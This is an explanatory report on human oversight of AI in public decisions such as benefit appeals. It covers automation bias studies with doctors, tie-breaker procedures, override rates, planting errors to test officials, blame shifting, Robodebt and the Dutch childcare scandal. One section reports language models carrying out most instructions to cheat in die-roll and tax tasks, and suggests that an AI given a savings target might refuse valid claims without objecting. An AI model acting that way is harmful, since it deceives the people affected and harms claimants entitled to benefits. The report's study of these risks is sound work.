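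Citations can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, when doctors were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the AI's citations supported its answer. If they thought at least one did, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and nobody assigned the citations at random. A passage can be about the right disease without proving the diagnosis, and an AI ruling can quote a real section of unemployment law that does not settle the claim. An agency could make these problems easier to spot by requiring the AI to state what each citation establishes. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which images meant to explain biased AI advice did not remove the harm it caused.

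### Advice during the consultation, and with real patients

Most of these studies used written cases, in which somebody has already chosen the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested conditions closer to an appeal hearing. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a randomly chosen subset, an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the assistant.

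When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time, so much of the agreement came from mistakes that doctors also make without the assistant. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The assistant helped most in the hardest quarter of cases and reduced accuracy by 7.7 points in the easiest quarter. The study exaggerates this contrast because it classed cases as hard or easy by how well the unassisted doctors had done on them. Doctors in the comparison group had no reference tools. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its authors' affiliations.

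The strongest results with real patients come from breast screening. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual reading by two radiologists. The reading workload fell by 44%, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common than under the usual reading. Sánchez suggests that AI may help more in screening because a radiologist can check a marked area quickly, while checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. If that is right, an AI that marks contradictory dates in a claimant's file should be easier to supervise than one that writes the ruling.

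There is less evidence on language models in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. It found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who didn't. This suggests that the doctors didn't copy the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show how they would have treated a wrong one.

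Earlier research found that a language model barely helps doctors, but several later trials show clear gains. Even so, the model alone has usually matched or beaten the doctor who uses it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled earlier studies and likewise found that adding a human did not consistently improve on the AI, though they call the evidence highly uncertain. Doctors also still follow wrong advice, and how often they do so varies widely with how it is presented. The newest model in these trials, GPT-5, dates from 2025, and stronger models will have moved more officials past their break-even point.

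### Who should judge first

The simplest way to protect an official's independence seems to be having her decide before she sees the AI's answer. Medical educators favour this for trainees, partly because it keeps their skills in use. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe a teaching method in which trainees must state their own reasoning before they read the AI's.

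The trial that compared the two orders did not find that doctors made more accurate decisions when they gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors use a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%. The AI alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

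Judging first has another drawback if the official does it half-heartedly. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors who knew that the AI's suggestions would follow got only 25.4% of their first answers right, compared with 37.2% for doctors who had no AI. They may have put less effort into answers they expected to revise, though the trial did not test this. Less effort would fit Athey and colleagues' prediction that people try less hard when the AI is good.

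The human can also sway the AI. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently. When doctors entered their own answers along with the case, all three of their diagnoses appeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses of a comparable doctor only 3% of the time. A benefits agency that wants a second opinion should therefore have the AI finish and store its assessment before the official enters a view.

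### Independent judgements with a tie-breaker

Berger and colleagues propose that a human and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second human, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this on ten existing sets of decisions, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos, predictions of rearrest and other tasks. They combined more than 41,000 human judgements with the AI's answers to calculate what the procedure would have produced. In all ten sets, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points on average. Weaker decision-makers gained the most. When the AI also explained its advice, the tie-breaker procedure was still better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three.

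The tie-breaker procedure did better because people with advice so often stuck to their first answer. When the AI was right and disagreed with them, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker sided with it 71% of the time. People with advice were better at resisting the AI's mistakes. They kept their own right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer in only 47% of such cases. But because the AI was right 77% of the time overall, the procedure gained more than it lost.

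That advantage may not last as AI improves. The next table shows the formula's results for a first official who is right 75% of the time, again assuming independent errors.

| Procedure | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Advice to an official who takes 95% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 92.6% | 98.1% |
| Advice to an official who takes 34% of right and 20% of wrong advice | 81.2% | 83.3% |
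| Independent judgements, tie-breaker right 75% of the time | 90.0% | 93.4% |
| Independent judgements, tie-breaker right 95% of the time | 96.0% | 98.5% |

If the tie-breaker is an ordinary colleague, two people who are each right 75% of the time can outvote a far better AI. Independent judgement is therefore most useful while the AI and the officials are about equally good, or when a real expert can settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior staff to break ties. But 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, and the first official has to decide every case without help. In Nevada, that would lose most of the time the AI is meant to save.

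An agency could keep the time savings by asking for a second opinion only when the official wants to override the advice. Suppose the same official, who accepts 95% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, can override only if a colleague who is right 75% of the time independently reaches the same answer. With the 99% AI, the formula gives 99.0% instead of 98.1%, and the colleague looks at fewer than 2% of cases. With the 90% AI, accuracy hardly changes, at 92.5%. If the colleague is an expert who is right 95% of the time, accuracy is 99.3% with the first AI and 93.5% with the second, both better than the AI alone.

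None of the trials above tested this arrangement. It would fail if getting the second opinion took so much effort that officials stopped overriding. To prevent that, the agency would have to send the file to the colleague automatically when an official disagrees, and include the colleague's time in its normal budget. It could also exempt claims for which accuracy is a poor guide, such as disputes about good cause, and let the referee who heard the claimant decide those alone.

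## Testing whether the official decides or rubber-stamps

A right to override the AI protects people only if officials examine its advice before accepting it. Agencies that keep figures on this often count overrides, but a careful official with a good adviser may override as rarely as one who signs everything. An agency needs to know how many of the AI's errors its officials catch, and how many new ones they introduce.

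### Green's survey of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for a person to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they describe an official who is free to disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information.

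Green first claims that people cannot do this job reliably. Almost any signature satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. In most of the studies Green reviews, people who were free to disagree with the algorithm were bad at judging when to do so. Explanations sometimes made them trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check. Green thinks the root problem is that an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

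The second claim is that oversight rules legitimise faulty tools. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it called the algorithm only a "second opinion". In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion, and upheld the sentence because it would have been the same without the score. Green replies that a tool is useful only if it is allowed to change decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to do so. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly complain that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people without making clear what the human does.

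Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which moves the burden of proof from the official to the agency. The agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm belongs in the decision. It would also have to run experiments, preferably with members of the public and then with its own staff, showing that people make better decisions when they use the algorithm. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public or an elected body had reviewed its report and approved. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

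Green argues that algorithms suit decisions that need little discretion, because they follow fixed rules and cannot adapt to unusual circumstances. Current language models can respond to a claimant's unusual story, so this is now a weaker reason to keep AI out of decisions that need discretion. Green's case for requiring evidence about how the official and the AI work together is as strong as before.

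### Replies to Green

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They think oversight can work if an agency divides it into several layers. An official checks single decisions, developers look for patterns across many decisions, and compliance officers enforce the rules. A referee might miss a wrong citation in one draft, while an analyst notices the AI's 400 citations of the same repealed section. Green's criticism applies only to human judgement at the moment of each decision, not to the other layers.

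Wilson and colleagues also judge oversight by how much harm it prevents. That can be a lower bar than the one many studies set, which is that people working with AI should do better than the better of the two alone. They cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which the combination fell short of that bar on average. A benefits office could also fall short of it and still have officials who catch the AI's most damaging mistakes.

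*How Context Matters*, a study of Polish caseworkers, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also affect how well staff oversee an algorithm. This finding is hopeful because an agency can change its rules more easily than how people think.

Green concedes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors, and that nobody yet knows how much oversight could improve with better design. So the disagreement is mostly about what to assume until an agency has tested its own arrangement. Green would assume that oversight fails, and the best-known cases give that assumption some support.

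### Poland's job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a 24-question form to sort unemployed people into three groups entitled to different help. The third group lost access to nearly all regular programmes, and HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reported that this group contained 33% of the unemployed. The software proposed a group and the caseworker made the final choice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) report in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that staff changed under 4% of the proposals. Another published figure is below 1%.

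Caseworkers accepted nearly every proposal, but many did not trust the software. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports an official evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Staff had to justify changing a proposal but not accepting one. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) reports that a trainer warned them that the ministry would check corrections and that they would "have to explain themselves".

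Some caseworkers got round this by changing the answers they typed in until the software proposed the group they wanted. The records show agreement in those cases, although the caseworker chose the group. Agreement also doesn't show that the proposals were right. The ministry had tuned the formula to put about 60% of people in the middle group and 20% in each of the others, so a proposal reflected a plan for rationing help as much as the person's needs.

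### Spain's police risk scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. Her score determines how much police protection she gets. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that officers leave the score unchanged 95% of the time, a figure from a 2014 study. Ten years later, officials still put the share at about 95%, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), The Star's reprint of a New York Times investigation.

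Eticas at one point reports this as 95% of police officers, but the figure is a share of scores. It would be the same if every officer changed one score in 20 or if one officer in 20 changed every score and the rest changed none. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) adds that officers could raise a score by hand. If they could not also lower one, a score the officer thought too high would always count as agreement.

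The Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had been scored at negligible or low risk. This is strong evidence that a low score doesn't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how many of the 55 an attentive officer would have identified. If most women who report violence receive low scores, many of the killings will be in that group even when the scores are reasonable. To assess the officers, an investigator would need to know how many women received each score and what else was in their files.

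### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, a US health insurer, used a program called PXDX that compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments the company would pay for. It approved the claims that matched and sent the others to a company doctor to refuse. Company documents obtained by ProPublica show that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

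The doctors were not public officials, but laws and regulations in many states require a doctor to review such refusals. Nobody can read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds, so the review time shows more clearly than any override rate could that the doctors did not individually examine most of these claims.

It does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because a list can be accurate even if nobody checks its results. ProPublica reported that the congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers pointed out in a letter to Cigna that about 80% of its denials in another category, requests for approval before treatment, were overturned. But denials are seldom overturned unless somebody contests them, and people with strong cases are more likely to do that. Cigna said the system sped up payment and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they used doctors in its network. On PBS, the reporter Maya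 Miller accepted that the program approved some claims automatically, but said the investigation was about the 300,000 claims it didn't approve.

### Why 98% agreement can mean almost anything

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 recommendations on benefit claims and 300 are wrong. Officials override 200 of the 10,000, correcting an error in 60 cases and overturning sound advice in the other 140.

The officials agree with the AI 98% of the time. They catch 60 of its 300 errors, or 20%, and let the other 240 through. They also add 140 errors of their own, so the agency makes 380 errors, compared with 300 if they had approved everything.

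The next table compares them with three other imaginary offices that receive the same advice.

| How officials treat the advice | Agreement | Errors caught | Sound advice overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Override 200 at random | 98% | 6 | 194 | 488 |
| Override as in the example | 98% | 60 | 140 | 380 |
| Override very selectively | 98% | 180 | 20 | 140 |

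Three of the offices have the same agreement rate, yet the worst of them has more than three times as many errors as the best. The officials in the example have some skill, since they catch ten times as many errors as they would by chance. They still do harm, because only 30% of their overrides are right, and overrides reduce the number of errors only if more than half are right. Since some errors are more serious than others, an agency should also record how much each one would have cost the claimant.

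Some regulators warn that a process may count as fully automated if people almost never disagree with the algorithm. A low override rate is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the rate is a bad target because officials can meet a quota by rejecting sound advice, as the second office does. The Dutch Data Protection Authority treats the override rate only as a starting point for further investigation.

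### Planting errors

The most direct test is to plant errors in officials' caseloads, which the Dutch authority suggests under the name "mystery shopping" in a consultation text from March 2025. The finished guidance followed that July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The authority doesn't say how many errors to plant or how to interpret the results. A workable procedure would be:

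1. Collect mistakes that the AI has really made, such as a missed document or the wrong section of law. Crude invented errors would make officials look more alert than they are.
2. Build them into copies of closed files with the names changed, so that no claimant has to wait. Where the official must hold a hearing, put the error into the draft for a real case and have a supervisor hold back the ruling until someone has corrected it.
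3. Include wrong approvals as well as wrong refusals, because officials may look harder for one than the other.
4. Keep planted errors rare, at perhaps one case in 100. Officials who meet a mistake every hour will be more vigilant than usual.
5. Record whether the official changed the outcome and for what reason. An official who rejects a bad draft because of a spelling mistake hasn't caught the error.
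6. Repeat the test after several months. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports experiments in which people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

The agency also has to allow for chance. If officials catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, a standard formula (the Wilson interval) gives the 95% range for their true catch rate:

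(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With 20 catches in 100 planted errors, this is (0.219 ± 0.081)/1.038, or roughly 13% to 29%. If the officials in the example did equally well on the AI's real errors, they would catch somewhere between 40 and 87 of the 300.

That range is narrow enough to show that most errors get through, but too wide to detect a modest improvement after training. With 80 catches in 400, the range narrows to between 16% and 24%. For a single official who catches two out of ten, it runs from 6% to 51%, so an agency should not rank or punish individuals based on a handful of planted errors. The formula also assumes that catches are independent. If the same few officials make most of them, the true range is wider.

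### Checking time, agreements and differences between officials

Planted errors show which mistakes officials miss, but not how often they overturn sound advice. The agency needs to audit ordinary decisions to measure that. A reviewer can decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the AI's recommendation or the official's ruling, and a second reviewer can settle any disagreement. The agency should report differences over value judgements, such as what counts as good cause, separately from errors.

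The sample must include agreements. In the 10,000-case example, an auditor who looked only at overrides would find the 140 errors that officials added and miss the 240 they let through. Officials would also learn that they can avoid inspection by agreeing with the AI. Only about 2.4% of the 9,800 agreements are errors, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 12. The agency can find more by taking extra cases from groups where it expects more errors, such as claims under a new law, and adjusting the totals to account for the extra cases.

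Time per case is easy to record and can reveal a complete lack of scrutiny, as it did at Cigna. But an average can hide rushed decisions. An official who spends an hour on one file and five seconds on each of the next 50 averages more than a minute per file. The agency should look at the full range of times and compare them with the lengths of the files. It can also log whether the official opened the evidence. Long times are weak evidence of scrutiny, because a file can sit open on a screen while the official is at lunch.

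Comparing officials works best when the agency assigns claims to them at random, so that each gets a similar mix. If the average official overrides 20 cases in 1,000, chance will usually produce counts between about 11 and 29. An official who overrides none and one who overrides 60 are therefore reviewing claims differently. To judge which of them is doing it well, the agency has to combine the counts with the audit results, because the bail judges who improved on their algorithm overrode it about as often as those who made things worse. Green also recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, which this comparison would reveal if a few officials were responsible.

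An agency that keeps none of these records may be unable to defend itself. In 2025 the Dutch regulator told the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, that after its software selected someone, meaningful human intervention did not always follow, or the authority had not been able to show that it did.

### Giving officials enough time

If the tests show that officials miss most errors, the obvious remedy is to limit their caseload. Evidence that haste weakens scrutiny comes mainly from people who do the work. In a ProPublica report republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group, former Cigna medical director Debby Day describes a dashboard that in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a request for approval before treatment. Colleagues told her they could not do the cases in that time "if you want to do a good job". Eticas cites a similar suggestion that Spanish officers question VioGén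 less as their workload grows.

None of this shows how many more errors an official catches with an extra ten minutes. The Dutch authority says no single length of time is right for every decision, and officials who trust the AI may finish early even when given more time. An agency can measure the effect of extra time by giving a random group of officials fewer cases and comparing the share of errors they catch with the share other officials catch.

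In Nevada, giving every AI ruling a thirty-minute review instead of a ten-minute one would take about 3,300 more hours over 10,000 cases. If reviewers then caught 150 errors instead of 60, without making more bad overrides, each extra correction would take about 37 hours of work. That may be worthwhile to stop a family losing its income, but probably not to correct a small overpayment.

### Asking for reasons when officials agree

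Requiring officials to give reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding would remove the imbalance in Poland's rule. The Dutch authority says training should enable staff to justify accepting an algorithm's output as well as rejecting it. But there is little direct evidence that writing reasons for agreement makes people catch more errors. Green includes written justification for overrides among the measures that agencies already use but researchers still need to evaluate.

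Reasons are also easier to produce than they used to be, because an official can copy them from the AI's draft or ask another AI to write them. A short question about the file would be harder to answer without reading it, such as which document the decision depends on, or what the strongest evidence against the recommendation is. The agency could ask one in a random tenth of the cases where the official agrees with the AI, and have a reviewer check the answers against the file. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, such as when using them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. The same probably applies to forms, so officials who had to complete a long one in every case would soon fill it with stock phrases.

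### Protecting officials who refuse

Officials also need to know that they can refuse the AI's advice without damaging their careers. The Polish trainer's warning shows how easily an employer can discourage corrections without forbidding them. Cigna threatened to dismiss Day, who says she was trying to review her cases properly. These accounts make it plausible that fear makes officials override the AI less often, but no trial has shown that protecting them leads them to catch more errors. Protection alone could also encourage overrides like those that made bail decisions worse.

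The Dutch authority says an agency should not punish officials for mistakes they make when overriding the algorithm, but should still be able to assess the quality of their work. It also warns that monitoring can make officials less willing to question the algorithm, which is a problem for every test described above. An agency can lessen this problem by telling staff in advance that planted errors exist, reporting results by team, and using individual results for training. It should treat a missed error and a bad override as equally serious when they do equal harm, because officials who fear only bad overrides will approve the algorithm's recommendations.

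These remedies may still leave officials adding more errors than they remove. Green argues for improving the tool or dropping it, because an algorithm that needs frequent correction was not ready for use. That does not help when the AI is right 97% of the time and the officials are less reliable, as in the 10,000-case example. There, the agency could require a second opinion before an override, or let the recommendations stand in routine claims and move its officials to cases where audits show that they improve the result. If it lets the recommendations stand, it should tell claimants that the AI decides routine claims, even if an official still signs the decisions.

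## Assigning responsibility when the advice is wrong

Some wrong advice will get past even attentive officials, and somebody then has to correct the decision and answer for it. Ministers and officials may escape blame by blaming the machine, which is a form of accountability laundering. Or the official who signed may take all the blame for a system she could not control. Both can happen in one decision, as when a minister avoids questions about an AI because its rulings carry a referee's name.

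### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a human operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early newspaper reports blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. The operators made a serious mistake, but they were relying on misleading readings.

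Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set time to take over. Any accident after the handover then looks like the pilot's failure, even though research shows that people are bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency.

Nevada's contract for its appeals AI could have the same effect. Its 90% accuracy target would allow 1,000 wrong drafts in 10,000. The vendor would still have met the contract's target, and every wrong draft that became a ruling would count as a referee's mistake.

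Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and the manufacturer faced the lawsuits. Elish notes that the technicians could not see the malfunction, and that months of investigation had traced it to the software before the accidents became public. A signing official is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the evidence against the AI's draft is often in the file. Her agency can still investigate first, examining the software and her workload before it blames her.

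### How delegation moves blame

Elish's cases show that the wrong person can be blamed, but not how easily people can shift blame to that person. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured this with students in Zurich. In each group of four, one player could divide 20 points fairly, with five each, or unfairly, with nine for himself, nine for a second player and one for each of the others. He could also let the second player choose. One of the other two could then give up a point to take up to seven from the rest of the group.

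First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. When first players delegated the choice and the second player chose the unfair split, the first player lost 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. Total punishment hardly changed, but most of it moved to the second player. The prospect of punishment also raised the share of first players who delegated from 17% to 56%.

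In another version, the first player could delegate only to a die. He lost 2.98 points when the die produced the unfair split, compared with 4.64 when he chose it himself. Delegating to a die reduced his punishment by about a third, while delegating to a person reduced it by more than two-thirds. In a later experiment by other researchers, the delegate could choose only between two unfair splits. Participants still punished the delegate more than they did when the first player chose directly, so people can blame someone who had no power to prevent the harm.

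An AI adviser could work like the die or like the person. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) compared AI and human advisers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* People received advice from GPT-4, advice from a person or no advice, then chose whether to keep 100 points or take 60 and give 40 to a charity. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment.

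| Behaviour of the person judged | Average points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| Kept everything, with no advice | 5.41 |
| Kept everything, as advised | 4.34 |
| Kept everything, despite advice to share | 6.12 |

Bad advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from an AI or a human. Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but did not punish them more.

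### Getting a machine to do the dishonest part

Delegation can also change what people are willing to do. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants reported the results of ten die rolls and earned a cent for each dot they reported, so lying paid. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine did the reporting, honesty depended on how they instructed it:

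- About 75% were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from.
- Only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The dial let people obtain a lie without spelling it out. In a further study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the agent was a human or a machine. Human agents carried out 25% to 40% of the instructions for full cheating across the die task and a similar task about tax, while language models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may behave differently. An explicit ban on the particular lie was more effective than a general reminder about honesty.

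These were small online tasks with only a few cents at stake, and a minister has more to lose. But telling an agency to "reduce overpayments" is a little like turning the dial. If the only way to reach the target was to refuse valid claims, human officials might object, while an AI might refuse the claims without objecting. The minister should therefore have to state the rule as well as the target. Köbis and colleagues add that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. That helps investigators only if the agency keeps every version of its instructions.

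### Whether following the advice protects an official

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In their first study, with 2,765 people, a judge who had followed an algorithm's advice to grant probation received about 9 points more blame on a 100-point scale than one who had decided alone, and a judge who had rejected its advice to imprison the driver received about 6 points more. Neither difference was significant in a second study of 1,423 people. Respondents also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the blame on the judge.

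This result looks inconsistent with Albright's explanation for the Kentucky results, that a recommendation lowers the blame judges expect. But judges may expect protection that the public does not give, or they may care more about blame from prosecutors and colleagues. The result also differs from Leib and colleagues' result, perhaps because a judge has a duty to use independent judgement. One respondent commented, "they hold the office".

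Doctors get more protection. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked US adults to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a malpractice case where chemotherapy harmed a cancer patient. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the study and added German samples, including doctors, because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

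| Participants | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the advice. In 2020, following the AI added 1.22 points to a doctor's reasonableness rating for either dose. By 2023 this advantage had shrunk to 0.42 points in the US. Doctors who followed the AI also scored higher in all four German comparisons, though two of those differences could be due to chance. In every sample, the doctor rated least reasonable was the one who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice. An expert who had spotted something special about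 the patient might do the same.

Studies of radiologists give similar results. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. Its lead author, Michael Bernstein, says that missing something the AI found could be legally worse than missing it with no AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half the participants sided with the patient when both the radiologist and the AI missed a brain bleed, but only a third did after learning how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong. An agency that publishes its AI's error rate may therefore protect its officials as well as inform claimants.

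A record of independent work also helps. The follow-up study *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* had 282 participants, according to its summary. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% blamed a radiologist who looked at a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and 53% blamed one who looked twice. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who gave their own opinion first were no more accurate. An agency could end up requiring a first opinion mainly because it looks good in court.

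### The incentive to agree

Suppose an official will receive blame *r* for wrongly rejecting the AI's advice and *f* for wrongly following it. If she thinks the advice has a chance *q* of being wrong, she can expect blame of (1 − *q*)*r* for rejecting it and *qf* for following it. To keep blame to a minimum, she should reject it only when

*q* > *r*/(*r* + *f*)

If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice bring equal blame, an official who wants to minimize blame will reject any advice that is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting correct advice brings twice as much blame, she has to be 67% sure that the AI is wrong. The threshold also rises when wrongly accepted advice is less likely to be discovered. Suppose the two mistakes bring equal blame when discovered, but every wrongful approval is discovered and only one wrongful refusal in five is. She will then sign a recommended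 refusal unless she is at least 83% sure that it is wrong.

None of these experiments tested benefits officials, who worry more about supervisors than juries. Their incentive to follow the advice may be stronger, as in Poland, where officials had to justify only their corrections to it, or weaker if nobody checks for either kind of mistake.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid social security. Sanders (2023), in *Humans Must Control Human-Serving AI*, calls it AI, but its central calculation was division. A computer took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of her claim. Unless she could prove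 otherwise, the government demanded money back.

Officials in the Department of Human Services designed the scheme while the government was looking for savings. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, took it to Cabinet in 2015. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but the Cabinet proposal left out their warning. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects that finding. The commission also found that the head of the department running the scheme knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent.

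Later warnings changed little. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against debts based on averaging alone. The department kept using the method and did not appeal. An appeal could have produced a public precedent. In 2018 a law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left the advice in draft.

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. A judge later found that it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The recipients were harmed first, and Sanders notes that the commission's findings included lost lives. Taxpayers then funded refunds, a settlement of A$112 million and a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025. In 2024, an official investigation found that 12 current and former public servants had breached their code of conduct.

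The software matched the records, averaged the income and generated many of the letters, but people chose the method, made recipients disprove their debts and ignored the legal warnings. They also removed the safeguard of having compliance officers review flagged payments and contact recipients to sort out discrepancies. Restoring that review would have helped only if managers had let staff reject the averaging.

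### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human officials acted as intermediaries in the Netherlands when the tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly before 2019. It often demanded that parents repay a full year's benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution.

From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International later reported that officials received no explanation of why the model had selected a case, so they could not tell whether there was any basis for suspecting the applicant.

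Human officials set the policies behind the harshest measures. The tax authority interpreted the law as requiring full repayment, and the highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until 2019. A fraud team stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected their childminding agency. In 2017 an internal legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in one such group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not follow the advice.

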